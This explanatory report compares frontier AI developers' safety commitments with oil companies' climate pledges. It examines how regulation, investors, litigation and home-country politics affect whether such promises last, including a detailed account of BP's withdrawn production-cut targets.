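# How home jurisdiction and investor pressure shape frontier AI developers' safety commitments

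## What climate pledges and AI safety pledges promise, and how to tell whether they last

Frontier artificial intelligence (AI) developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train models that are among the most capable of their time. They publish safety commitments, which are promises about how they will test, secure, delay or withhold models that could do serious harm. The oil majors, large investor-owned oil and gas companies such as BP, Shell and ExxonMobil, have a longer history of public promises, in their case about greenhouse gases. Companies in both industries have since weakened or withdrawn some of their promises.

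The main things that might keep a company to a promise once it becomes expensive are regulation, shareholders, litigation and the political culture of its home country. Oil companies have made and abandoned climate pledges under all four, so their record is a natural place to study how well each one works.

### Quantities and conditions

In a climate pledge, a company usually promises to cut its emissions below their level in a baseline year by a set date, such as 2030. An absolute target limits total tonnes emitted. An intensity target limits emissions per unit of energy sold, so a company can meet it while its total emissions rise. For example, a company that cuts emissions per unit by 20% but sells 30% more energy emits 4% more than before. A target can also limit how much oil and gas a company produces, as BP's did in 2020.

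Which emissions a climate pledge covers matters as much as the size of its target. Gordon and Ziman (2018), in *Petroleum Companies Need a Credible Climate Plan*, describe the three "scopes" that companies use to classify emissions. Scope 1 covers a company's own operations, such as drilling and refining. Scope 2 covers the production of the electricity and other inputs it buys. Scope 3 covers everything beyond its facilities, mainly the emissions from customers burning its fuel, and is by far the largest of the three for an oil company. Gordon and Ziman wanted targets for all three scopes, with demanding near-term dates, because they believed that distant targets that depend on future breakthroughs invite delay.

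In a typical safety commitment, a developer promises that if a model can do X, it will apply safeguard Y or stop. Developers set out these conditions in a frontier safety framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find one. The broadest example is the set of commitments from the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Twenty companies signed them, promising to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). A promise not to develop or deploy is a pause commitment, and Anthropic dropped its own in February 2026. By late 2025, eight of the twenty signatories had still not published the framework they had promised.

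A conditional pledge requires little of a developer until the condition is met, so the developer can hold it for years without having to show that it would follow through. The developer also tends to decide whether the condition has been met, whereas an oil company would find it harder to deny missing a production target. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes this self-assessment by developers its central criticism of voluntary AI commitments: the same laboratory defines what safety means, evaluates its own models and interprets the results.

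### Three tests of durability

A commitment is durable if the company leaves its content intact and follows it even once doing so hurts the company. To judge this, it helps to ask whether the company has weakened the text, whether it has followed the commitment when doing so hurt it, and whether anyone outside the company can enforce it.

Suppose a developer publishes this pledge: "If our tests show that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, we will not release it until an outside laboratory has tried and failed for 30 days to defeat its safeguards."

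A year later the developer replaces "an outside laboratory" with "qualified reviewers" and deletes the 30 days. The pledge still reads as a promise not to release a dangerous model, but the developer's own staff could now do the review in an afternoon. A reader would find the change only by comparing the two versions clause by clause.

Zhu (2026) made that comparison on real frameworks in *Silent Revision*, tracing 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Developers gave some explanation for eight of the revisions, but failed to identify 64% of the changes in them, or 30% if mentioning the general type of commitment affected is enough. Developers also added 173 new commitments in the same revisions, and if these count as changes too, the share that weakened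 something falls to just under half. Language models helped with the coding and ran the reliability checks, and no second person coded the documents independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

A company can weaken the wording of a pledge without weakening its practice. It may simplify a document while tightening its internal procedures, or it may have learned that its first threshold was badly chosen. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) allows for both possibilities, and adds that outsiders can hardly tell adaptation from retreat unless the company publishes its rationale.

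The second test applies only when keeping the pledge would hurt the developer's business. Suppose the invented developer's newest model crosses the threshold in the same week that a rival releases a comparable product. The developer keeps its promise under pressure if it waits out the 30 days and loses customers, and breaks it if it releases the model on day 12. If no model has ever crossed the threshold, an unbroken record is weak evidence that the developer would keep its pledge under pressure. A developer that rewrites its pledge one week and releases the model the next has complied with the current text, so its conduct should be compared with the text in force when the pressure began.

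Who could act against a release on day 12 depends on whether the pledge has legal consequences. If it exists only on the developer's website, journalists and customers can complain, but nobody can force the developer to comply. If a law requires developers to follow their published frameworks, a regulator can seek a penalty. If the developer used the pledge to sell shares, investors may have a legal claim that it misled them. All of these responses depend on evidence, and outsiders who cannot see the test results may never learn that the model crossed the threshold. Courts can also do little to enforce a vague promise, such as one to act "where appropriate".

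### Four pressures

Regulation is the most direct pressure. It can come from a company's home jurisdiction, the country or state whose law and politics govern its incorporation and headquarters, or from a host market, a place whose rules the company must meet to sell there. California, for example, now requires large developers that materially change their frameworks to publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. Governments can also weaken this pressure by repealing rules or using national law to override stricter state law.

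Shareholders can influence a company by voting, holding board seats or threatening to sell their shares. Gordon and Ziman described large investment funds using shareholder votes to demand climate plans from oil companies. An activist investor, who uses a stake to force a change of strategy or directors, may also want such a plan, or may want the company to abandon a pledge that lowers its profits.

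Litigation can turn a pledge into an obligation when a court orders a company to act or makes it pay for misleading people. But companies also sue to overturn rules, and the fear of being sued gives their lawyers a reason to prefer vague pledges or none.

Political culture is what voters, officials, employees and customers in the home country expect of a company. If they expect restraint, a company that retreats from its pledges loses its reputation and sometimes staff. But a company may be punished for restraint where people prize cheap energy or national technological leadership. American officials designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a contract dispute. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* reports that no other AI company, including Chinese ones, had faced this designation.

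### The White House commitments of 2023

The most complete attempt to check whether AI companies keep their promises covers their voluntary commitments to the US government. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, released in August 2025.

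The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
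|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | Mark AI-made audio and images so that people can recognize them | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests | 64% |
| Societal risk research | Support safety teams, safety research, privacy and child protection | 55% |
| Information sharing | Exchange information on risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
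| Red-teaming | Attack their own models, with outside experts, to find dangers | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as cancer and climate change | 35% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Model-weight security | Protect the files that make up a model from theft and leaks | 17% or 23% |

The two figures for model-weight security differ because the study's text gives the data company Palantir zero on this commitment, while its score table gives Palantir full marks. Model-weight security is the weakest area under either figure. The top score, for watermarking, overstates the industry's performance because companies that make no audio or image models received the points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

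The companies' mean score across all 30 indicators was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, ranked in the top six and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The first seven signatories also scored higher than the eight that followed, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's practices already fitted the commitments.

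That suspicion limits how well the scores can measure durability. All sixteen companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, but such reports also help sell the models. The study does not isolate cases in which compliance was expensive, and it cannot separate what companies did because of the pledge from what they would have done anyway. A company that did the work but published nothing scored zero. Secrecy has some justification for model-weight security, where details could help a thief. It has much less justification for rewards to outsiders who find flaws, since these work only if outsiders know about them. Eight companies scored zero on those rewards too. The answer on the third test is clearer, because the White House created no mechanism to monitor the commitments and they carried no penalties.

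The study's evidence ends on 31 December 2024, so it covers an earlier political period. After Donald Trump won the presidential election that November, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories whether they would keep their commitments, for its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Inflection AI and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI and Amazon spoke in general terms about working with the government, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Trump's administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but never formally undid the voluntary commitments. In March 2025, as reported in People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), Anthropic removed the commitments from its website, and its co-founder Jack Clark said the company still meant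 to honour them.

Newer arrangements now cover much of what the earlier commitments did. Wang and colleagues had found only OpenAI and Anthropic sharing non-public information with the government. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let federal officials test their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). That August the White House was drafting a voluntary procedure for vetting new models, and Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that it had no plans to publish the details. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document calling for each company to set up four layers of checks, including outside assessment and independent board-level supervision. The accord leaves legislation for later. Trump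 called it "morally binding", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Three years after the first commitments, the American government was again relying on promises it could not enforce, and had made one part of the system harder for outsiders to check.

### How far oil is a guide

Oil companies' climate pledges are a useful comparison for AI safety pledges because companies on both sides of the Atlantic made them, and did so long enough ago to see which ones lasted when prices or politics changed. Frontier AI developers face the same kinds of pressure and must also satisfy investors who have paid for very large projects. However, the two industries differ in ways that affect how much we can infer about one from the other.

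Outsiders can measure most oil pledges because production figures appear in company accounts. Emissions are harder to measure. Gordon and Ziman complained in 2018 that no single authority set the method, so companies could choose their own and did not have to verify the result. Even so, emissions pledges gave outsiders a number to dispute. AI thresholds often lack a number, and those that have one may lose it in a later version. Google DeepMind's framework once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of a dangerous acceleration of AI research. Zhu found that a later version referred only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates, while the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

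The cost of keeping a promise also differs between oil companies and AI developers. When oil prices rise, an oil company forgoes more profit on every barrel it has promised not to produce, so it has more reason to delay its cuts. But the oil it leaves in the ground can still be sold later, and a competitor's new well does not make that oil worthless. If an AI developer holds back a model, a rival may overtake it within a few months, and the model may lose most of its commercial value.

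This fear can persist even when everyone accepts the danger. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms facing a risk of disaster that would permanently end the profits of both. Under certain conditions, including one on how heavily the firms discount the future, the only stable outcome is that both keep racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies a related model to the White House accord and concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. Safety measures would still help in that model, but if audits made safety research more productive, the companies would respond to the lower risk by racing faster, which would offset 26% to 34% of the gain. These results come from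 simplified models rather than observations of real firms, but they suggest that a promise binding only one developer is harder to keep than an oil company's target, and that rules covering all competitors may matter more in AI.

Oil companies and AI developers also differ in ownership. The European and American oil majors were publicly traded when they made their climate pledges, so any investor could buy shares, propose a resolution and vote. OpenAI and Anthropic were private when they made their first safety commitments, and their investors could press them privately. Google, Meta and Microsoft were already listed or had listed parents, and the contrast is narrowing now that Anthropic has prepared a listing of its own.

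Governments treat AI as a strategic asset, as they have long treated oil, but the contest over AI is more openly a race between countries, and officials can present a company's delay as a national loss. According to Basu, Trump increasingly regards American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. A US developer that pauses a model therefore has to answer to a home government that wants it to stay ahead, and that same government would have to write any federal law making the pause enforceable.

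## Why European oil companies pledged more than American ones

By the end of 2020, the largest European oil companies had promised to reach net zero by 2050, meaning they would remove or offset as much greenhouse gas as they still emitted. ExxonMobil and Chevron had made no such promise. The European pledges differed mainly in how they treated customers' emissions (Scope 3).

*The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell* (Li, Trencher and Asuka, 2022) compares the share of capital spending that the four companies put into low-carbon energy from 2010 to the third quarter of 2018. The figures therefore show what the companies were doing before most of the pledges.

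| Company (home country) | Net-zero pledge at the end of 2020 | Did it cover Scope 3? | Low-carbon share of capital spending, 2010–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP (UK) | By 2050 | Yes, for the oil and gas it produced itself | More than 2% |
| Shell (Netherlands and UK) | By 2050 | Yes, through emissions per unit of energy sold | 1.33% |
| TotalEnergies (France) | By 2050 | Only for customers in Europe | Not studied |
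| Equinor (Norway) | By 2050 | Yes | Not studied |
| ExxonMobil (US) | None | No | About 0.2% |
| Chevron (US) | None | No | About 0.2% |

BP's share was roughly ten times that of the American companies but still very small. After a decade of such spending, BP had about 2,000 megawatts of renewable capacity, which Li and colleagues equate to two large gas-fired power plants.

### What companies told investors and what they did

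The broadest study of the gap, *Transition, hedge, or resist?* (Green, Hadden and colleagues, 2022), covers the ten largest investor-owned oil companies from 2004 to 2019. It examines whether companies that sounded greener also behaved differently. The researchers coded what executives said about subjects such as carbon pricing, national laws and international agreements in 1,747 calls with investors, totaling about 16.1 million words. They assessed conduct using six measures of each company's operations: emissions, flaring (the burning of unwanted gas at the well), energy efficiency, the mix of oil and gas, commitments to future production, and low-carbon investment deals.

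The four researchers chose investor calls because executives can face legal and financial consequences for what they tell investors. Paasha Mahdavi, one of the four, argued in UC Santa Barbara's *'A Drop in the Bucket'* that this makes it harder to spin or lie on a call than in an advertisement. Even so, they found very little connection between what a company said and what it did. Executives became less hostile to climate policy between 2010 and 2018, but their businesses changed only modestly, and none of the ten companies was moving away from fossil fuels.

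The most ambitious companies, including Shell and Equinor, were hedging, which means buying some wind farms or charging stations in case climate policy tightens while keeping oil and gas at the centre of the business. According to Mahdavi, even these companies spent less than 0.1% of their revenue on renewables and low-carbon projects. That figure looks far lower than BP's 2% in the table mainly because BP's figure is a share of capital spending, which is much smaller than revenue. If a company's revenue is twenty times its capital spending, 2% of its capital spending equals 0.1% of its revenue.

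If a company makes a climate pledge as a hedge against strict regulation, and that regulation then looks less likely, the company has little reason to keep the pledge.

European companies such as Shell and BP opposed climate policy less than Chevron and ExxonMobil did, but Italy's Eni and Spain's Repsol were exceptions. Mahdavi therefore attributed the variation to national policy and to the corporate and investor culture of each company's home country, rather than to a simple division by continent.

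Published accounts of this research disagree about the effect of regulation. The 2035 Initiative's *Oil companies aren’t cleaning up their act fast enough on climate*, a policy brief based on the study, describes companies in more strictly regulated markets as more likely to resist than to hedge. This could happen if the companies own many refineries or fracking wells there. Tighter rules would force them to pay for retrofits or write off the assets, so they would have more reason to fight the next rule than a company with few assets there.

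However, Green and colleagues report the opposite in the abstract of their article, where the companies that had made more progress tended to be based in, or to sell in, places with stricter environmental regulation. In both accounts, these companies also had smaller refining businesses. The abstract deserves more weight on regulation because it summarizes the peer-reviewed article and fits Mahdavi's view that domestic policy can change how companies behave. The brief may have misstated the result.

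The abstract groups companies based in strict jurisdictions with companies that sell there, so some of the apparent influence of a company's home government could instead come from the markets where it sells.

### Pledges, actions and money

Li and colleagues followed fewer companies but looked at their promises more closely. They counted 39 climate and energy terms in the annual reports of BP, Shell, Chevron and ExxonMobil from 2009 to 2020. They scored each company every year on 25 indicators, 14 covering pledges and disclosure and 11 covering actions. A company gained a point for a step towards clean energy, lost one for a step that contradicted it, and scored zero if they found no evidence either way. They also examined spending, earnings, production and reserves.

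European companies changed their language the most. Shell's annual reports mentioned low-carbon energy 59 times at the start of the period and 503 times at the end. BP used the word "climate" 171 times in 2020 alone, compared with 45 times in all twelve of Chevron's reports. ExxonMobil is harder to compare because it published only short summaries in every year but 2020.

European companies also scored higher on the indicators, especially after 2016, but most of their points came from pledges and disclosure. Chevron and ExxonMobil never scored above zero for action. BP scored highest overall, partly because it was the only one of the four to announce cuts to its oil and gas production.

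Some of the European companies' actions contradicted their pledges. In its annual report for 2019, BP promised to shift investment away from oil and gas, yet that year it added 58,000 square kilometres to the area where it could explore. Shell said it would stop exploring in new areas after 2025, and its undeveloped acreage then grew by about 38,000 square kilometres in 2020. Li and colleagues suspect that the deadline encouraged Shell to explore faster beforehand. Shell had also promised to invest $1–2 billion a year in renewables from 2018 to 2020, but it disclosed a figure only for 2020, which was $0.9 billion.

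The companies' production did not follow their pledges. Shell's output rose by about 25% between 2015 and 2020, a period in which it bought the gas producer BG Group. ExxonMobil, which made the weakest promises, was the only one of the four whose output fell steadily, from about 4.5 million barrels of oil equivalent a day in 2011 to 3.8 million in 2020. Li and colleagues attribute this decline to market conditions, since ExxonMobil openly rejected cutting production for the climate. It argued that if one company produced less, another would produce more.

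Li and colleagues did not study why European and American companies differed, but they offer some guesses. European governments had set stricter climate policies for longer, while the first Trump administration weakened regulation in the United States. BP and Shell may also have had more experience with renewables and managers more willing to engage with climate change.

They are more confident about why a company would pledge more than it carries out. A pledge improves its image and relieves public pressure, which gives it more time to continue its main business. American congressional investigators later found internal documents, described in a report published by the Senate Budget Committee, in which some companies recognized that they could not reach goals they had endorsed in public. It is therefore risky to treat the larger European pledges as a sign of greater commitment, since they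 may instead reflect greater public pressure on European companies.

### Home politics

The best evidence that this pressure came from the home country predates the pledges. *Climate change and the oil industry* (Skjærseth and Skodvin, 2003) compared ExxonMobil, Shell and Statoil (now Equinor). All three sold similar products in the same world market, but they had responded differently to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrialized countries. Shell supported the treaty and set targets for its own emissions, Statoil supported it but took fewer steps than Shell, and ExxonMobil opposed it and set no targets.

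Skjærseth and Skodvin first looked for an explanation inside the companies. They compared how much each depended on the most polluting fuels, how much bad publicity it had received, and how well it was organized to learn from outside events. The differences between the companies were too small to explain why their strategies differed. The disastrous oil spill from the tanker Exxon Valdez in 1989, for example, had not changed ExxonMobil's position on climate.

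They then compared the politics of the Netherlands, Norway and the United States. They considered how strongly the public in each country wanted environmental protection, how ambitious the government's climate policy was, and whether government and industry usually cooperated or fought. The Netherlands ranked highest, followed by Norway and then the United States, and the companies ranked in the same order. *Strategic Responses to Global Climate Change* (Levy and Kolk 2017, first published in 2002) also treats the home country and each company's own history as sources of diverging pressure on oil companies.

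But home politics did not explain when companies changed their positions. Shell went from opposing climate policy to supporting it around 1997 and 1998, and Skjærseth and Skodvin found no shift in Dutch politics large enough to account for the timing. The American government signed the Kyoto Protocol in the same period, but ExxonMobil did not change its position.

One explanation is that companies responded to the rules they expected. The European Union was determined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, so European oil companies gave up hope of stopping it and began to prepare. The US Senate had already passed a resolution that made American ratification very unlikely. ExxonMobil concluded that the treaty would never bind it and made no plans in case it did.

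The same reasoning fits the years before 2020. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie says European companies followed the EU's push for net zero after the 2015 Paris climate agreement, while the US government's indifference left American companies free to concentrate on oil and gas. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's journal, cites a Dutch court's 2021 order that Shell cut its emissions as an example of European pressure. But Shell made its first Scope 3 pledge in 2017, so the order cannot have caused that pledge, although fear of such cases may have contributed.

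### Investors, reserves and expected demand

Investor pressure may also explain the difference. Wood Mackenzie calls investors highly influential in Europe, where demand was growing for funds that consider environmental and social criteria. According to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Why Oil Companies Support Renewable Energy*, American companies argued that investors who wanted a greener portfolio could buy shares in specialized clean energy companies, so ExxonMobil did not need to become one.

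Skjærseth and Skodvin doubted that shareholders explained the difference between Shell and ExxonMobil, because shareholders had pressed both. In May 2002, 20.3% of ExxonMobil's shareholders backed a resolution asking for a renewable energy plan, but the company did not change course. Their analysis describes the situation around 2000, however. Climate-minded investors had become more powerful by 2020, and in 2021 they helped replace directors at ExxonMobil. Many large funds also own shares in both European and American oil companies, which makes it harder to treat their shareholders as separate groups.

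Investors' expectations about profit could matter as much as their views on climate. In the 1990s, ExxonMobil's average return on capital was about three percentage points higher than Shell's. Kolk and Levy suggested that weaker results pushed Shell and BP to look for new businesses. Skjærseth and Skodvin reply that a company with weak results might equally avoid risky investments that take years to pay off. The financial figures fit both explanations, and choosing between them would require more cases.

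The size of a country's oil reserves would be a simpler explanation, but it does not fit the pledges well. A company whose home fields are running out has less to lose from moving away from oil, and American companies had the shale boom at home. Equinor is the clearest exception because its pledge covered Scope 3 even though Norway has large reserves, depends heavily on selling them, and owns most of the company. The companies' worldwide reserves do not explain the pledges well either. Li and colleagues found that BP's and Shell's estimates of their oil reserves grew between 2015 and 2019, while their climate pledges became more ambitious.

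The companies may also have disagreed about future demand for oil. BP suggested in 2020 that demand might already have peaked, and a company that believes this has a commercial reason to diversify. ExxonMobil expected people to continue to need its products for decades.

This explanation is hard to separate from home politics, because a forecast of oil demand is partly a forecast of what governments will do. Around 2000, Shell's planning scenarios assumed that the Kyoto Protocol would enter into force in some form, while ExxonMobil was spending heavily to prevent regulation. Both companies had lost money on renewables in the 1970s and 1980s, so different experience doesn't explain their different forecasts. Skjærseth and Skodvin conclude that the companies saw different prospects because they looked in different places.

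Executives' personal views also complicate the comparison. John Browne led BP to accept climate policy early. Lee Raymond, then head of ExxonMobil, reportedly called European suggestions that Americans drive smaller cars a form of neo-colonialism. Such views may have shaped company policy, or each company may have chosen a leader whose views suited its home country.

Six companies are too few to settle these questions. Four are European and two are American, so any difference between Europe and the United States will appear to explain the pledges. Regulation, investor culture and expected demand all differ between the two regions, and they also influence one another. For example, European investors had more reason to ask for climate plans if they expected strict laws.

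The larger sample used by Green and colleagues adds less evidence than its size suggests. Ten companies over fifteen years give about 150 yearly observations, but a company almost never changes its home country, so the comparison still rests on ten companies from a handful of countries. The most useful cases are the companies that break the pattern. Eni and Repsol operated under the same EU law as TotalEnergies and still opposed climate policy more than Shell or BP did, so EU law alone cannot explain the European position. Equinor seriously weakens the domestic reserves explanation, which is the only explanation that a single case weakens that much.

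### How the gap narrowed

American companies began to narrow the gap when Chevron in 2021 and ExxonMobil in 2022 announced that they aimed for net zero by 2050. Both targets covered emissions from the companies' own operations but not those of their customers, and Chevron's covered only emissions from producing oil and gas.

Oil Change International's *Big Oil Reality Check* (2022) assessed the climate plans of eight large European and American companies and rated all of them "grossly insufficient" overall. Chevron and ExxonMobil received that rating on every criterion, so the European companies did somewhat better on individual criteria. Oil Change International campaigns against fossil fuels and sets a demanding standard, but its verdict is close to what Li and colleagues found in the companies' accounts.

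The larger shift came from Europe, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and oil and gas prices rose. Grist's *Big Oil has moved on from greenwashing. Here’s the new playbook* (2026) reports on an analysis of the industry's messages by Clean Creatives, a group that urges advertising agencies to stop working for fossil fuel companies. In 2020 the companies promoted algae fuel, carbon capture and green hydrogen. After the invasion they presented oil and gas as essential to energy security, and by 2025 they were also saying that AI data centres would need oil and gas.

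By 2023 the law firm CMS judged that the gap between European and American companies' strategies had "closed considerably". CMS's *Energy Transition 2025* (2025) described a shift among the large companies back towards finding, extracting and selling fossil fuels. By then BP had abandoned its production pledge, which had been the most ambitious. CMS was comparing business strategies, which can converge even while the companies' stated goals for 2050 still differ.

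Home politics cannot easily explain this convergence. European governments did not repeal their main climate laws in 2022 or 2023, but European companies weakened their plans anyway. The change common to companies on both continents was in the price of oil and gas. The political difference between Europe and the United States therefore helps explain which companies made large pledges, but it did not keep them to those pledges when fossil fuels became more profitable.

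Another oil shock in 2026 made the industry's new message harder to defend. Solar and wind power had become cheaper, and the researcher Robert Brulle told Grist that arguments about cost and energy security no longer favoured fossil fuels. But the higher oil price also made each barrel more profitable, which gave the companies another reason to keep producing.

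## How BP promised production cuts and then dropped them

In August 2020 BP promised to cut its oil and gas production by about 40% from 2019 levels by 2030. No other oil major had made such a promise. BP weakened the target in February 2023 and abandoned it in February 2025. BP publishes its production figures and its shareholders vote every year, so outsiders can follow the retreat and much of the pressure behind it.

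### The 2020 plan

Bernard Looney became BP's chief executive in February 2020 and announced its net-zero goal. The August plan added targets for 2030. S&P Global (2020) reported that BP expected its output to fall from 2.6 million barrels of oil equivalent a day to around 1.5 million. It also planned to increase its low-carbon investment tenfold, to about $5 billion a year.

BP's production target excluded its large share in Rosneft, the Russian oil company, as Oil Change International (2020) pointed out. According to the press release carried by KeyFacts Energy, BP also planned to reach the target "through active portfolio management", which would include selling oil fields. A field usually keeps producing under its new owner, so BP could meet its target without an equal fall in world output.

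In a note to staff that BP published, Looney denied that the company was turning its back on oil and gas, and said a smaller business would cope better with low prices. Prices were then very low because of the pandemic, so the promised production cut would cost BP little. BP was cutting 10,000 jobs, and Argus Media reported that it halved its dividend, the first dividend cut since 2010, on the day it announced the plan.

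### The first retreat

Energy prices rose after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so keeping the promise meant giving up more profit. BP's underlying profit more than doubled that year to $27.7 billion, Vivienne Walt reported in *Fortune* (*BP vowed to help set the oil and gas industry on a greener path*, 2023). On 7 February 2023 Looney announced the record profit and a weaker target. BP now expected to produce about 2 million barrels a day in 2030, which S&P Global (2023) put at 25% below the 2019 level. It would spend up to $8 billion more on oil and gas by 2030, and up to the same amount on businesses ranging from renewables to convenience stores.

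The table shows how BP's targets for 2030 changed. The percentages are reductions from 2019.

| Plan | Oil and gas production | Emissions from the oil and gas BP produces | Emissions from BP's own operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | About 40% | 35–40% | 30–35% |
| February 2023 | About 25% | 20–30% | 50% |
| February 2025 | No cut: 2.3–2.5 million barrels a day, close to the 2024 level | Target withdrawn | 45–50% |

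BP tightened the target for emissions from its own operations while it weakened the other two. By early 2025 it had cut these emissions by about 38%. BP can lower them while selling as much oil as before, so this target did not conflict with its main source of profit.

Looney denied that BP was changing direction. On a call with investors, transcribed in Insider Monkey's *BP p.l.c. (NYSE:BP) Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), he said the company was more confident than ever in its 2020 strategy. BP's shares rose 8% that day and reached a three-and-a-half-year high the next morning, according to Reuters' *BP's shares hit 3-1/2-year high after it cuts emissions targets* (2023). The weaker target may explain only part of the rise, since BP also increased its dividend and share buybacks.

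Looney resigned in September 2023 because he had not fully disclosed past relationships with employees. His successor, Murray Auchincloss, kept the remaining target at first, but BP was already moving away from it. Output in the last quarter of 2023 was 2.32 million barrels a day, 2.4% higher than a year earlier (S&P Global, 2024). BP nevertheless told investors in February 2024 that its "destination remains unchanged".

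### The valuation gap

Investors valued BP well below its rivals. Such a gap puts pressure on directors because a cheap company is easier to take over. It also attracts activist investors, who profit if the share price catches up.

BP's shares fell nearly 18% in 2024 while its competitors' shares rose (Staley, 2025, *How energy giant BP went from eco poster child to possible takeover target*). In July 2025, BP's market value was $85 billion, compared with nearly $500 billion for ExxonMobil (Blum, 2025, *‘Too far, too fast’*). ExxonMobil's greater size explains part of that difference, but almost twenty years earlier BP had ranked one place above it on *Fortune*'s list of the largest companies by revenue.

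The 2020 strategy contributed to the gap. BP produced 17% less oil and gas in early 2025 than at the end of 2019, so it had less to sell when prices rose. Its low-carbon investments also disappointed because profit margins in wind and solar shrank and drivers switched to electric cars more slowly than BP had expected.

Other causes had little to do with climate policy. BP was still paying more than $1 billion a year in penalties for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. It had also written off $24 billion on its Rosneft stake after the invasion of Ukraine. Blum estimates that the spill and the loss of Rosneft's dividends together cost BP about $2 billion a year. Jason Gabelman, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, also criticized BP for changing its strategy three times in five years. If he is right, BP's retreats from the plan, as well as the plan itself, may have hurt its shares.

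### Elliott's stake and the reset

In February 2025 news emerged that Elliott Management, an American hedge fund known for confronting companies' boards, had taken a stake in BP. The stake was about 5%, worth roughly $4 billion at BP's market value that July. Elliott reportedly wanted BP to sell major assets, especially in clean energy, and invest more in oil and gas. Neither company commented when *Fortune* asked about the stake.

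Holders of only about 58% of BP's shares voted at the April 2025 annual meeting, so a 5% stake like Elliott's amounted to about 8.6% of the votes. Elliott would still have needed many allies to remove a director, because a director needs half the votes to be elected. It could hope to find them because other investors were also unhappy with BP's returns. Directors who expect to lose such a vote have good reason to make concessions before it takes place.

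Auchincloss announced what BP called a "fundamentally reset strategy" on 26 February 2025. The details are in BP's *Growing shareholder value* (2025):

- BP would raise oil and gas investment to about $10 billion a year, which Blum describes as an increase of almost 20%.
- It would invest $1.5–2 billion a year in low-carbon and related businesses, over $5 billion a year less than it had planned.
- It would sell $20 billion of assets by the end of 2027.
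- It withdrew every target it had first announced in August 2020.

BP's four new main targets covered cash flow, debt, costs and returns, and it planned to use them in setting pay. It kept its ambition to reach net zero. The reset mainly cancelled a planned decline in production. Argus Media's *BP raises oil and gas output goal in strategy reset* (2025) noted that the new production range left little room for growth, because BP had already produced 2.36 million barrels a day in 2024.

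The dates suggest that the reset was less of a response to Elliott's pressure than Staley describes. BP had first weakened the production target two years before anyone reported Elliott's stake, under the chief executive who had introduced the target. BP's chair, Helge Lund, said the board had spent the previous 12 months working on the new direction. Lund had an interest in making the board look independent, but a company of BP's size could hardly have rewritten its whole spending plan in a few weeks.

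Elliott may still have made the reset faster or more drastic. The fund could have started buying shares well before the press found out, and BP's directors may have expected an activist to appear once the shares had fallen so far. The asset sales match what Elliott reportedly wanted, but BP also needed to reduce its debt, so it might have sold many of the same assets anyway.

### How climate-minded shareholders voted

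Other shareholders pressed BP in the opposite direction. Follow This, a Dutch campaign group, repeatedly filed shareholder proposals asking BP for stronger emissions targets. The percentages below come from the results BP published in 2019 and in each year from 2021 to 2026.

| Year | What shareholders voted on | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Investors' proposal on climate disclosure, with the board's support | 99.14% |
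| 2019 | Follow This proposal | 8.40% |
| 2021 | Follow This proposal | 20.65% |
| 2022 | BP's own net-zero report | 88.53% |
| 2022 | Follow This proposal | 14.86% |
| 2023 | Follow This proposal | 16.75% |
| 2024 | Re-election of Helge Lund as a director | 95.89% |
| 2025 | Re-election of Helge Lund as a director | 75.72% |
| 2026 | Board's proposal to end two climate reporting duties | 47.47% (75% needed) |
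| 2026 | Investors' proposal on oil and gas spending | 25.85% |
| 2026 | Election of Albert Manifold, the new chair | 81.77% |

Follow This has no vote result for 2020 because Looney persuaded its founder, Mark van Baal, to withdraw a proposal in late 2019. According to van Baal, Looney said he wanted to work with the group on climate action within BP. BP announced its production cut the following summer.

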